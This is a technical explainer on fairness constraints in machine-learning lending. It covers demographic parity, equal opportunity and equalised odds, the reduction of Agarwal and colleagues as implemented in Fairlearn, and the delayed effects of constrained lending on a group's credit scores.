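# Fairness constraints in machine learning: reduction methods such as Fairlearn, and their delayed effects on groups

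## Background: fairness constraints, and decisions that change people

A fairness constraint requires some statistic of a machine-learning model's decisions, such as the share of loan applicants accepted, to be equal or nearly equal across groups of people. In the usual example, a bank gives each applicant a credit score, which rises with the chance of repayment, and lends to everyone above a threshold. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which might be two races or two sexes, and scores in group A are lower on average. If the threshold is the same for everyone, the bank accepts a smaller share of group A than of group B. Computer scientists have developed several ways to train a model that keeps this gap small. But a loan also changes the borrower, so a bank can close the gap and still leave group A worse off.

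### Learning a lending rule

The bank learns its rule from data on past applicants. Each applicant has features X, such as income, payment history and loan size, and a label Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted. The bank also records the protected attribute G, the group membership across which a fairness constraint compares people. A classifier h turns the features into a decision, where h(X) = 1 means the bank grants the loan and h(X) = 0 means it refuses. The classifier can be a simple threshold on a score or something more complex, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

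Training is a search through some family of classifiers for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the n past applicants, that is, the one with the lowest average error:

err(h) = (1/n) × (number of applicants i for whom h(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ)

A bank's classifier makes a mistake when it approves a loan to someone who defaults or refuses one to someone who would have repaid. The bank wants a low probability of error over the whole population its applicants come from, but it has only a sample of that population, taken at one time, so it minimises the average error on the sample. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, where "empirical" means that the error is measured on the sample. In constrained empirical risk minimisation, the bank looks for the lowest average error among only the classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint.

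Hiding the protected attribute from a model does not make its decisions fair, because other features often carry the same information, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For instance, ZIP code often correlates with race, as Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note in a loan example in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Fairness constraints therefore apply to the model's decisions, whatever features it uses.

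### Three definitions

The table gives hypothetical counts for 300 applicants under a single lending rule. It includes what the refused applicants would have done with a loan, which a real bank does not observe.

| | Would repay | Would default | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: applicants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Group A: loans | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group A: share accepted | 80% | 20% | 50% |
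| Group B: applicants | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Group B: loans | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Group B: share accepted | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The share of a group that receives the favourable decision is its selection rate. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups:

P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = B)

The rates in the table are 50% and 70%, so the rule fails by 20 percentage points.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who would succeed, here those who would repay:

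P(h(X) = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

The bank accepts 40 of 50 such people in group A and 120 of 150 in group B. This share, also called the true positive rate, is 80% in both groups, so the rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

Equalised odds adds a matching condition for people who would default:

P(h(X) = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

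The bank lends to 20% of the would-be defaulters in group A and to 40% of those in group B. These are the false positive rates, and because they differ, the rule fails equalised odds. In practice a bank would set a tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and accept any rule with a smaller gap.

The same decisions can therefore pass one test and fail the other two, so choosing between the tests requires an argument. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity from earlier work by Dwork and others. The first is that the bank could choose carefully in group B but lend to 70 people picked at random from group A. The selection rates would match, but the result would be unfair. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on group A and predicts repayment there poorly. The second objection is that demographic parity forbids perfect prediction whenever the groups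 repay at different rates. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would lend only to those who would repay, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 150 of the 200 in group B, so the selection rates would be 50% and 75%. Equal opportunity and equalised odds both permit this. Hardt and colleagues argue that, under these two tests, the lender bears more of the cost of poor prediction and so has a reason to collect better data on every group.

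Hardt and colleagues' definitions also have limits, one of which they prove. All three tests use only the joint counts of group, outcome and decision. Two populations can have identical counts even though their groups differ for different reasons, and the same rule may seem fair in one population and unfair in the other. No test that uses only the counts can tell these cases apart. A bank also can't simply impose every attractive condition at once. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that calibrated scores do not in general satisfy a condition equivalent to equalised odds. Scores are calibrated if a given value implies the same chance of repayment in either group.

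The four-fifths rule in American employment law is similar to demographic parity. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). In the table the ratio is 50/70, or about 0.71, so the lending rule would fail this test if it applied to loans. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of the two rates, whereas demographic parity usually uses their difference, and it allows a fair amount of inequality. It also has exceptions, such as for gaps that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

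But the four-fifths rule does not govern loans. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no mention of it in the US fair-lending regulations. They trace it to Californian guidance of 1972 and describe it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. According to one participant, the 80% figure was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Developers of software toolkits have since turned the rule into a fairness metric, which Watkins and Chen regard as a misreading of the law.

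The law is changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the employment guidelines unconstitutional, and a proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The US consumer-finance regulator now holds that the main credit-discrimination statute does not authorise liability for unintended disparities, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations are challenging that change in court. These legal changes affect who has to care about the mathematics of fairness constraints.

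### Where to apply a constraint

A bank can intervene in the data before training, in the training itself, or in the decisions of a finished model. Agarwal and colleagues find drawbacks in the existing methods at each stage. Methods that alter the data usually target one definition of fairness and aim to produce a single cleaned data set for every learning algorithm. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the resulting classifiers often remained substantially unfair. Methods that build fairness into training tend to work only for particular kinds of classifier, and often enforce a weaker condition than the one the bank wanted. Adjusting a finished model, known as post-processing, works for many definitions and has provable guarantees, but it may miss the most accurate fair classifier, and the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides. Agarwal and colleagues were arguing for their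 own alternative, a reduction, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and calls it repeatedly on reweighted data. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn implements it.

Hardt and colleagues view post-processing more favourably, mainly because it requires no change to a complicated training system. They also prove that it is as accurate as any method that meets the same fairness constraint when the original score is the best possible predictor, though real scores rarely are. The table shows how the method works when the bank has only the model's yes-or-no decisions and wants equalised odds. The bank must choose four numbers: for each group, the probability of lending to a person the model accepted and the probability of lending to a person it refused. A small linear programme finds the choice with the fewest expected errors.

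The best choice here is to leave decisions about group B unchanged. In group A, the bank randomly turns down 1 in 15 of the accepted applicants and lends to 4 in 15 of the refused ones. On average, it then accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would default, just as in group B. Expected errors among the 300 applicants rise from 70 to 80, and all ten extra errors are loans to people in group A who will default. The bank has equalized the error rates by making its decisions about group A less accurate, since it had no way to make those about group B more accurate. With access to the underlying scores, it could set a separate threshold for each group and might do better. However, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that group-specific thresholds may face legal challenges.

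### The population after the loans

The bank counts those ten defaults as ten errors in its calculation, but each default also harms the borrower by lowering their credit score and making the next loan harder to get. A repaid loan raises the score, so once the bank has lent, the people in group A no longer have the scores they had in the training data.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds are static constraints because the bank evaluates them on a fixed population, without accounting for how its decisions change that population. The delayed impact of those decisions is the later change they cause, for example in a group's mean credit score. Liu and colleagues observe that people usually justify fairness constraints as protection for a disadvantaged group, but often without a rigorous argument that the constraints protect it.

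A calculation from the table shows why the argument is needed. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points, a default lowers it by 100, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Under the original rule, 40 people in group A repay and 10 default. The group gains 2,000 points and loses 1,000, so its mean score rises by 10.

Now the bank adopts demographic parity and raises group A's selection rate to 70%, which means 20 more loans. The new borrowers must come from the 50 people it had refused, of whom only 10 would repay. If the bank could identify all 10, the extra loans would still bring 10 defaults, and the group's mean would rise by 5 points instead of 10. If it had to choose among the 50 at random, about 4 of the 20 would repay and 16 would default, and the mean would fall by 4 points. The bank would fully meet the constraint in either case. It could also meet it by cutting group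 B from 140 loans to 100, which would have no effect on group A's scores.

The result reverses if four in five of the refused applicants would have repaid. With the same 20 loans, the mean would then rise by about 14 points instead of 10. This might well be the case for a lender that has underestimated a group for years. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-round model of this kind of lending and find that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can, in either case, lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Their model and the arithmetic above both assume that a refusal has no effect on average. In reality, a refused application can lower a score, but by much less than a default does.

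A claim that a lending rule is fair can therefore mean several things, each requiring different evidence. It may mean that the rule meets its constraint on the training data, which anyone with the records can check by counting. Or it may mean that the rule will also meet the constraint on new applicants from the same population, a statistical claim that is less certain when groups are small. The 80% acceptance rate among would-be repayers in group A comes from 50 people, so it has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points even if the rule was fixed in advance. If the bank fitted the rule to those same 50 people, the estimate could be further off.

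The claim could instead mean that group A will be better off a year later because of the rule. This causal claim depends on how a loan affects borrowers who would not otherwise have got one. Ten times as many records of the same kind would cut the standard error to less than 2 points, but they would show how far a default lowers a borrower's score only if the bank had also followed its borrowers after the loan.

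## How a reduction turns a fairness constraint into weighted training runs

A bank usually already has software that trains classifiers, such as logistic regression or decision trees, by minimising errors. The software has no setting for demographic parity, but the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues lets the bank use it to train a constrained lending rule. The bank assigns a penalty to each gap between groups, adds the penalties to the training loss for accepting each past applicant, and trains an ordinary classifier on those losses. Then it adjusts the penalties and trains again. The bank needs to know each applicant's group during training, because the losses depend on it, but the finished rule can work without it.

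### The constraint as a set of inequalities

Agarwal and colleagues write every constraint in one form:

Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of averages computed from the classifier's decisions, such as the share of group A that it accepts. Each row of the matrix M combines some of these averages into a comparison, and c lists the limits on those comparisons.

Demographic parity for groups A and B needs three averages: the selection rates in group A (μ_A), in group B (μ_B) and among all applicants (μ_all). The groups' rates are equal exactly when each equals the overall rate. The form allows only inequalities, so the bank writes each equality as two inequalities, one to stop the group's rate being too high and one to stop it being too low. The table shows these inequalities for the lending rule from the background section, which accepts 50% of group A, 70% of group B and 63.3% of all 300 applicants.

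| Constraint | Row of M (for μ_A, μ_B, μ_all) | Left-hand side for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺: group A's rate is not too high | 1, 0, −1 | −13.3 points |
| A⁻: group A's rate is not too low | −1, 0, 1 | +13.3 points |
| B⁺: group B's rate is not too high | 0, 1, −1 | +6.7 points |
| B⁻: group B's rate is not too low | 0, −1, 1 | −6.7 points |

If every limit in c is zero, the rule breaks A⁻ and B⁺. To allow a tolerance, the bank sets the limits above zero. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* points out that such a limit applies to the distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit. With only two groups, the difference can be that large only if they are the same size. Here group B makes up two-thirds of the applicants and pulls the overall rate towards its own, so a limit of 2 points allows the groups to differ by up to 3. To keep them within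 2 points of each other, the bank would have to set the limit at about 1.3.

Agarwal and colleagues also add an allowance for sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups.

Ratio constraints fit the same form. For two groups, the four-fifths rule becomes 0.8μ_B − μ_A ≤ 0 and 0.8μ_A − μ_B ≤ 0. Fairlearn also has a ratio constraint, but it compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Group A's ratio is 0.79 against the overall rate and 0.71 against group B's rate, so a bank that set Fairlearn's ratio to 0.8 would enforce a more lenient constraint than the four-fifths rule.

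### Which definitions fit

For each average in μ(h), the bank chooses a quantity between 0 and 1 and a set of people to average it over. The quantity can depend on the classifier's decision, but membership in the set cannot.

Equalised odds meets this condition because people's groups and repayment records stay the same whatever classifier the bank tries. The bank averages its decisions separately for repayers and defaulters in each of groups A and B. Comparing each of these four averages with the overall average for repayers or defaulters gives two inequalities, making eight in all. Equal opportunity keeps the four that concern repayers. If the bank instead averages a quantity that is 1 for a mistaken decision and 0 for a correct one, the same construction requires equal error rates. Fairlearn also lets a bank compare groups only within income bands, since the classifier does not affect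 income either. Its developers advise caution here because past discrimination has affected incomes.

Predictive parity does not meet the condition. It requires that the same share of accepted applicants repay in each group. Under the lending rule above, 40 of the 50 borrowers in group A repay (80%) and 120 of the 140 in group B (86%). These percentages cover only the people the bank accepted, and that set changes with every new classifier. Calibration, described for credit scores in the background section, has the same problem because it compares people who receive the same prediction.

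This matters because the bank wants to weight each applicant separately by their effect on the constraint. Group A has 100 applicants, so accepting one more always raises its selection rate by 1 percentage point, regardless of the other 99 decisions. But the effect of accepting one more defaulter on the share who repay depends on who else the bank has accepted. If it has accepted 50 people of whom 40 repay, the share falls from 80% to 78%. If it has accepted 10 of whom 8 repay, the share falls from 80% to 73%.

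A bank can impose several fairness definitions at once by adding rows to M. But if the definitions contradict each other, Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees are vacuous.

### Why the method mixes classifiers

Suppose the bank's software can produce only two classifiers. One is the lending rule above, h₁, which makes 70 errors on the 300 applicants. The other, h₂, accepts 65% of group A and 60% of group B and makes 75 errors. Neither satisfies demographic parity. But if the bank picks one at random for each applicant, choosing h₁ with probability 1/5 and h₂ with probability 4/5, it accepts 62% of both groups and makes 74 errors on average.

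Such a draw is a randomised classifier, which Agarwal and colleagues call Q. They allow it because it gives better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier can. It also makes the problem easier to solve. The error rate of Q is the weighted average of its members' error rates, and the same holds for every average in μ. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) explain in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* that this turns a search through separate classifiers into a convex problem, in which the bank can move gradually from one mixture to another.

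The averaging rule again holds only when the rates are measured over fixed sets of people. If one classifier accepts 10 people in group A, all of whom repay, and another accepts 90, of whom 45 repay, an even mixture accepts 50 on average, of whom 27.5 repay. The mixture's repayment rate is therefore 55%, whereas the average of the two classifiers' rates, 100% and 50%, is 75%.

The drawback is that two applicants with identical records can get different answers. According to Fairlearn's documentation, its predictions can change when rerun on the same data, though users can access the underlying probabilities. A loan officer might find it hard to defend a refusal that depended on a random draw.

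### A price for each gap

The bank now looks for the randomised classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues attach a price λₖ to each constraint k. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, and it cannot be negative. If vₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of row k, as in the last column of the table, then the bank's total charge is

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (vₖ(Q) − cₖ)

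This function is the Lagrangian, L. Of two imaginary players, the classifier player chooses Q to make L small, and the multiplier player chooses the multipliers to make L large. Boubekraoui and colleagues call them a learner and an auditor.

If Q breaks a constraint, the multiplier player can raise L without limit by raising that constraint's multiplier. If Q satisfies every constraint, the multiplier player does best by setting all the multipliers to zero, which leaves only the error rate. A classifier player who prepares for the worst multipliers therefore picks the most accurate Q that satisfies the constraints, which is what the bank wants. To make the algorithm work, Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers. They call the cap B, but this report uses Λ to avoid confusion with group B. A higher cap leaves less room for violations and requires more training runs.

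The example with two classifiers shows where the game settles. Let the limits be zero, and put the same price λ on A⁻ and B⁺ and no price on the other two constraints. For h₁ the two left-hand sides add up to 20 percentage points, and for h₂ they add up to −5. The charges are then:

L(h₁, λ) = 70/300 + 0.20λ

L(h₂, λ) = 75/300 − 0.05λ

When λ is below 1/15, h₁ has the lower penalized error, and when λ is above 1/15, h₂ does. At 1/15, h₁, h₂ and any mixture of them all have a penalized error of 74/300. The mixture of one-fifth h₁ and four-fifths h₂ also has no gap, so changing λ cannot raise its penalized error. Neither player can do better by changing its choice, so this mixture and λ = 1/15 form an equilibrium. Its value, 74/300, is the error rate of the best fair mixture.

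If the classifier player had to choose a single classifier, the game would have no equilibrium. The multiplier player would raise the penalty on whatever gap that classifier left, and the classifier player would switch to the other classifier. John von Neumann's minmax theorem guarantees that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium when both players can randomise, and that the order in which they choose does not matter. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives the same justification for randomised classifiers in problems with more than two possible decisions.

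### The algorithm

With two classifiers, the bank can solve the game by hand. A family of decision trees or neural networks contains too many classifiers to list, so Agarwal and colleagues have the players play repeatedly. In each round, the multiplier player updates the multipliers using the exponentiated gradient rule, and the classifier player responds with the best classifier for those multipliers.

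1. Give each constraint k a score θₖ, starting at 0.
2. Turn the scores into prices: λₖ = Λ × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
3. Work out the cost of accepting and of refusing each past applicant at these prices, and train a classifier on the costs. Call it hₜ, where t is the number of the round.
4. Let Q̂ be the randomised classifier that draws from h₁, …, hₜ with equal probability, and let λ̂ be the average of the prices so far.
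5. Calculate how much each player could gain by moving away from these averages. The multiplier player's best response to Q̂ is to set all prices to zero if Q̂ satisfies every constraint, and otherwise to put the whole of Λ on the constraint that Q̂ violates most. The classifier player's best response to λ̂ comes from one more training run. If neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance ν, stop and return Q̂.
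6. Otherwise add η × (vₖ(hₜ) − cₖ) to each score, where η is a chosen learning rate, and go back to step 2.

A constraint's Lagrange multiplier grows while the classifiers violate the constraint and shrinks while they satisfy it by a margin. The exponential keeps every multiplier positive, and the 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers add up to less than Λ.

In round 1 all the penalties are equal. The penalty for group A's rate being too high cancels the penalty for its being too low, so the first run is ordinary training with no constraint.

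On the two-classifier example, with Λ and η both set to 1 and all limits at zero, the algorithm picks h₁ in rounds 1 and 2 because the constraint multipliers are still too small to favor h₂. It picks h₂ in rounds 3 and 4, and from round 5 on it repeats a cycle of one h₁ followed by four h₂. The solution is the average over all rounds. After 104 rounds, 22 of which picked h₁, the groups' average selection rates differ by 0.3 percentage points and the average number of errors is 73.9. The latest classifier alone has a gap of either 20 or 5 percentage points, however long the algorithm runs.

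The averaging scheme comes from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. They proved that a player who reweights its options in this multiplicative way does almost as well, on average, as if it had played the best fixed strategy from the start. The shortfall, r, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, provided that the player chooses a suitable learning rate. For any fixed prices λ and any randomised classifier Q, two steps then follow:

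L(Q̂, λ) ≤ average over rounds of L(hₜ, λₜ) + r ≤ L(Q, λ̂) + r

The left-hand inequality is Freund and Schapire's result applied to the multiplier player. The right-hand one holds because each hₜ had the lowest Lagrangian value under its own round's multipliers, so Q could not have had a lower one. Together they mean that no choice of multipliers can raise the Lagrangian value of Q̂ more than r above the value of the game.

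Freund and Schapire used the same scheme to derive boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Boosting trains each new classifier with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction instead sets the weights by an applicant's group and outcome, so all the repayers in group A have the same weight in a given round.

### The cost of accepting an applicant

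Step 3 calls for costs, and for demographic parity they follow from the Lagrangian in a few lines. The prices on A⁺ and A⁻ pull in opposite directions, so only their difference matters. Let λ_A be the price on A⁺ minus the price on A⁻, and define λ_B in the same way. These net multipliers can be negative. A negative λ_A means that group A's selection rate has been too low. For a single classifier h and n past applicants,

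L(h, λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{h(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ} + λ_A(μ_A − μ_all) + λ_B(μ_B − μ_all) − constant

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The constant contains the limits, which do not depend on h.

Let p_A be group A's share of the applicants, so that the group has n × p_A members. Accepting one of them raises μ_A by 1/(n × p_A) and raises μ_all by 1/n. The first change adds λ_A/(n × p_A) to the charge, and the second subtracts (λ_A + λ_B)/n. Accepting a defaulter also adds an error, worth 1/n. Multiplying everything by n gives the costs for applicant i, whose own group is G:

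cost of accepting = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + λ_G/p_G − (λ_A + λ_B)

cost of refusing = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 0}

Minimising the total of these costs over the training data is cost-sensitive classification, in which each example has its own cost for each possible prediction. Only the cost of accepting contains multipliers, because a refusal adds nothing to a selection rate. Dividing by p_G makes the adjustment larger in a small group, because each decision changes that group's selection rate more.

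For equalised odds, the adjustment depends on the outcome as well as the group, and the bank divides the net multiplier by the share of applicants with that combination. The original lending rule fails equalised odds only because it accepts a larger share of defaulters in group B than in group A. If each group's defaulters are one-sixth of the applicants, and the net multipliers on them are −0.05 for group A and +0.05 for group B, the cost of accepting a defaulter falls from 1 to 0.7 in group A and rises from 1 to 1.3 in group B. If the multipliers on repayers are zero, their costs don't change.

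### From costs to labels and weights

Most training software accepts a label and a weight for each example, but not a separate cost for each decision. To convert the costs, the reduction sets the new label to whichever decision has the lower cost and the weight to the difference between the two costs. A learner that minimises weighted error on the new data also minimises total cost on the original data. Fairlearn's *grid_search.py* does this in two lines of code, which set each example's label to 1 if its signed weight is positive and 0 otherwise, then drop the weight's sign.

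Now suppose group A makes up 20% of the applicants and group B 80%. The table shows the labels and weights for two pairs of net multipliers. With −0.1 for group A and +0.1 for group B, the multipliers add to zero, so the adjustment is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5 in group A and 0.1/0.8 = +0.125 in group B. With −0.3 and +0.3, the adjustments are three times as large.

| Past applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting at ∓0.1 | New label and weight | Cost of accepting at ∓0.3 | New label and weight |
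|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | −0.5 | 1, weight 1.5 | −1.5 | 1, weight 2.5 |
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 0.5 | 0, weight 0.5 | −0.5 | 1, weight 0.5 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | 0.125 | 1, weight 0.875 | 0.375 | 1, weight 0.625 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0 | 1.125 | 0, weight 1.125 | 1.375 | 0, weight 1.375 |

At the smaller multipliers, every label stays the same. In group A, the learner's penalty for rejecting someone who would repay is three times its penalty for lending to someone who would default. In group B, the penalty for lending to someone who would default is slightly larger than the penalty for rejecting someone who would repay.

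The adjustment δ moves the threshold for a loan. For an applicant who repays with probability q, accepting has an expected loss of 1 − q + δ and refusing has an expected loss of q. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss when q is above (1 + δ)/2. Without an adjustment, the threshold is 50%. At the smaller multipliers, it falls to 25% in group A and rises to about 56% in group B.

These separate thresholds apply only if the classifier has group membership as an input. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, build on earlier work to set out the best possible classifier with and without that input. Without it, the adjustment depends on how likely a person with the applicant's features is to belong to each group. Suppose ZIP code is the only clue to group membership. Where 60% of applicants belong to group A, the average adjustment is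 −0.25 and the threshold is 37.5% for everyone, including members of group B. Where only 5% belong to group A, the threshold is nearly 55% for everyone, including the few applicants from group A. A bank that leaves the protected attribute out of its classifier's inputs can still equalise the groups' selection rates, but the help goes to people whose features are typical of group A and misses members of group A whose features are more typical of group B.

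### When a default counts in the applicant's favour

At the larger multipliers, the training labels of the defaulters in group A change to "accept", although these people did not repay. The error of accepting one of them adds 1 to the total penalty, but narrowing the gap subtracts 1.5, so the penalty falls by 0.5.

When the multipliers have equal size and opposite sign, the labels of group A's defaulters flip from refuse to accept once that size exceeds group A's share of the applicants, here 0.2. At exactly 0.2, these defaulters have zero weight and drop out of the training data. The labels of group B's repayers flip from accept to refuse only if the size exceeds group B's share, 0.8. Labels therefore flip at smaller multipliers in smaller groups.

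If the classifier can see the group, then once the labels flip it can accept all of group A, since every example there has label 1. That usually overshoots, and the next update lowers the multiplier. If it can't see the group, the learner has to weigh the flipped examples against examples from group B that have similar features. Take 100 applicants from the ZIP code where 60% belong to group A, and suppose that 30% of each group repay. Without a constraint, the bank refuses them all, because 70 would default. At the smaller multipliers, label 0 still has more total weight than label 1, 52.5 to 37.5. At the larger ones, label 1 has more, 73.5 to 38.5. If the learner has no other information about the applicants, it then accepts all 100, including 42 people in group A who will default.

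The Lagrangian counts those 42 loans as errors that the bank makes in exchange for a smaller gap. It contains no term for what a default does to the borrower's credit score, so the algorithm will approve such loans whenever they satisfy the constraint with the fewest added errors. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* warns that the toolkit's algorithms can bring a measure of unfairness close to zero without making the results fair.

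### What the learner actually minimises

The argument so far assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Few learners do, because this error changes in jumps as the classifier changes, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Song and colleagues describe an earlier author's test for whether a convex surrogate leads to the right decisions. The test compares how steeply the losses for the two labels change at the point where the classifier is undecided. Weighted logistic regression passes. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 in group A, it gives the correct threshold of 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 25%. In group B, the threshold is 1.125/(1.125 + 0.875), or about 56%. But the test assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. An ordinary logistic regression on a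 handful of features is less flexible, so the classifier it returns in step 3 may not be the true best response. The algorithm still runs, but its stopping rule can miss some of the players' possible gains because it uses this learner to measure them.

Flipping labels also avoids negative weights, which much training software cannot handle. Without flipping, the bank would have to give group A's defaulters a weight of −0.5 on label 0. A weight of +0.5 on label 1 has the same effect on the weighted error.

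### Loan offers and credit scores

A bank might offer a full loan, a smaller loan or nothing. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the algorithm to such cases by requiring equal rates across groups for every possible decision, so the bank doesn't have to name one as the favourable outcome. Their version can also enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* also uses cost-sensitive training to handle several decisions, but replaces each full training run with a few steps of gradient descent on a single model before updating the penalties for violating the fairness constraints. That should save a lot of computation when the model is a large neural network.

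Other lenders want a score and leave the decision to a loan officer. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, require the share of people above any given score to be nearly the same in each group, so that selection rates nearly match wherever the loan officer later sets the threshold. This creates infinitely many constraints, one for each possible threshold, so they use a finite grid of thresholds and turn every pairing of an applicant with a threshold into a training example for cost-sensitive classification. They also study bounded group loss, a constraint that puts a ceiling on each group's average prediction error. Under this constraint, labels never flip, and if a group's error is above the ceiling, all its members get more weight, whatever their outcomes.

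### Searching over a grid of multipliers

A bank that does not want to randomise can use grid search, the second reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. It trains one classifier for each of a range of multipliers and keeps the one with the best balance of error and unfairness. In Fairlearn, this balance is a weighted sum of the error rate and the largest constraint violation, and the user can set the weights.

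Grid search works because every classifier in the best mixture minimizes the same objective, which is error plus constraint violations weighted by the equilibrium Lagrange multipliers. If the grid contains those multipliers, training will return a classifier that does as well on this objective as any in the mixture. But that classifier may not satisfy the constraint on its own. In the two-classifier example, grid search can return only h₁ or h₂. With equal weights on error and violation, it would choose h₂, which makes 75 errors, compared with 74 for the mixture, and leaves a gap of 5 percentage points.

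For demographic parity with two groups, the search has only one dimension. The adjustments to the cost of accepting always satisfy

p_A × δ_A + p_B × δ_B = 0

so the bank can choose δ_A and calculate δ_B from it. In the example where group A is 20% of the applicants, δ_B is always −δ_A/4, and an adjustment of −0.5 in group A goes with +0.125 in group B. Ten values of δ_A take ten training runs. Equalised odds needs two dimensions, because the bank chooses one adjustment for repayers and another for defaulters.

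Each further group adds one dimension to the grid for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. Agarwal and colleagues combined sex with a two-way division by race, which gave four groups, so a grid would have had three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. With ten values per dimension, that would have taken 1,000 training runs for the first and 1 million for the second. They judged both too many and used only the exponentiated-gradient algorithm, whose theoretical limit on rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Fairlearn's grid search has accepted more than two groups since version 0.4.6, but its default is still ten points in total, which are widely spaced in three dimensions and more so in six.

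## Running the reduction in Fairlearn

Fairlearn is an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness in machine-learning models. Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research started it in 2018 as code to accompany the reductions paper, which he co-wrote. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, he and his co-author Hanna Wallach then tried to bring the research into industry and found that few teams needed to constrain a yes-or-no classifier. Many more needed help measuring unfairness, so the project now puts much of its effort into measurement tools and worked examples. It has been independent of Microsoft since 2021. The latest release, 0.14.0, came out in June 2026, and the draft release notes in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* list maintenance work and small fixes but no changes to the reductions.

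### Setting up a run

A run for demographic parity takes a few lines of code:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from fairlearn.reductions import ExponentiatedGradient, DemographicParity

model = ExponentiatedGradient(
    LogisticRegression(),
    DemographicParity(difference_bound=0.01),
    eps=0.01, max_iter=50, eta0=2.0, run_linprog_step=True,
)
model.fit(X, y, sensitive_features=group)
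decisions = model.predict(X_new)
```

Here `X` holds the past applicants' features, `y` their repayment records and `group` the protected attribute. All the numbers are Fairlearn's defaults.

The base learner is logistic regression, the ordinary training algorithm that the reduction calls in each round. A bank can use any model that accepts a weight for each training example and predicts 0 or 1. Boosted trees qualify, but the nearest-neighbour classifier in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, does not accept weights. If a pipeline rescales the data before passing it to the base learner, the bank also has to set `sample_weight_name` so that the weights reach the base learner.

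The labels must be 0 and 1, and some constraints depend on which outcome is labelled 1. The code above assumes that 1 means a repaid loan. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example with data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, uses 1 for a default, so a "positive" prediction there means a refusal. Demographic parity is the same under either coding, because equal acceptance rates imply equal refusal rates. Equal opportunity depends on the coding, because Fairlearn's class for it, `TruePositiveRateParity`, compares people whose label is 1. If those are the defaulters, the class equalises the share of defaulters that the bank refuses in each group. To equalise the share of refusals among people who would repay, the bank needs `FalsePositiveRateParity` instead.

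The Taiwanese example also discards many of the customers who paid, so that defaulters make up half of the training data instead of 22%. Discarding them does little harm under equalised odds, the constraint used there, which compares the groups separately among repayers and among defaulters. Under demographic parity, the same step would change the gap in selection rates that the bank is constraining. The lending rule from the background section has a gap of 20 percentage points. If the bank dropped half of the repayers at random, the same rule would have a gap of about 24 points on the remaining data.

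### The constraint's own bound

Fairlearn has a class for each definition of fairness, including `DemographicParity`, `EqualizedOdds` and `ErrorRateParity`. Each takes either a `difference_bound` or a `ratio_bound` between 0 and 1, but not both. If neither is set, Fairlearn uses a `difference_bound` of 0.01. A ratio bound can also have some slack, which is zero by default.

The `difference_bound` parameter limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the rates of two groups of equal size can differ by up to twice the bound. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, two such groups have selection rates of 60% and 20%. Each rate is 20 points from the overall rate of 40%, so a `difference_bound` of 0.2 would allow the 40-point gap between them.

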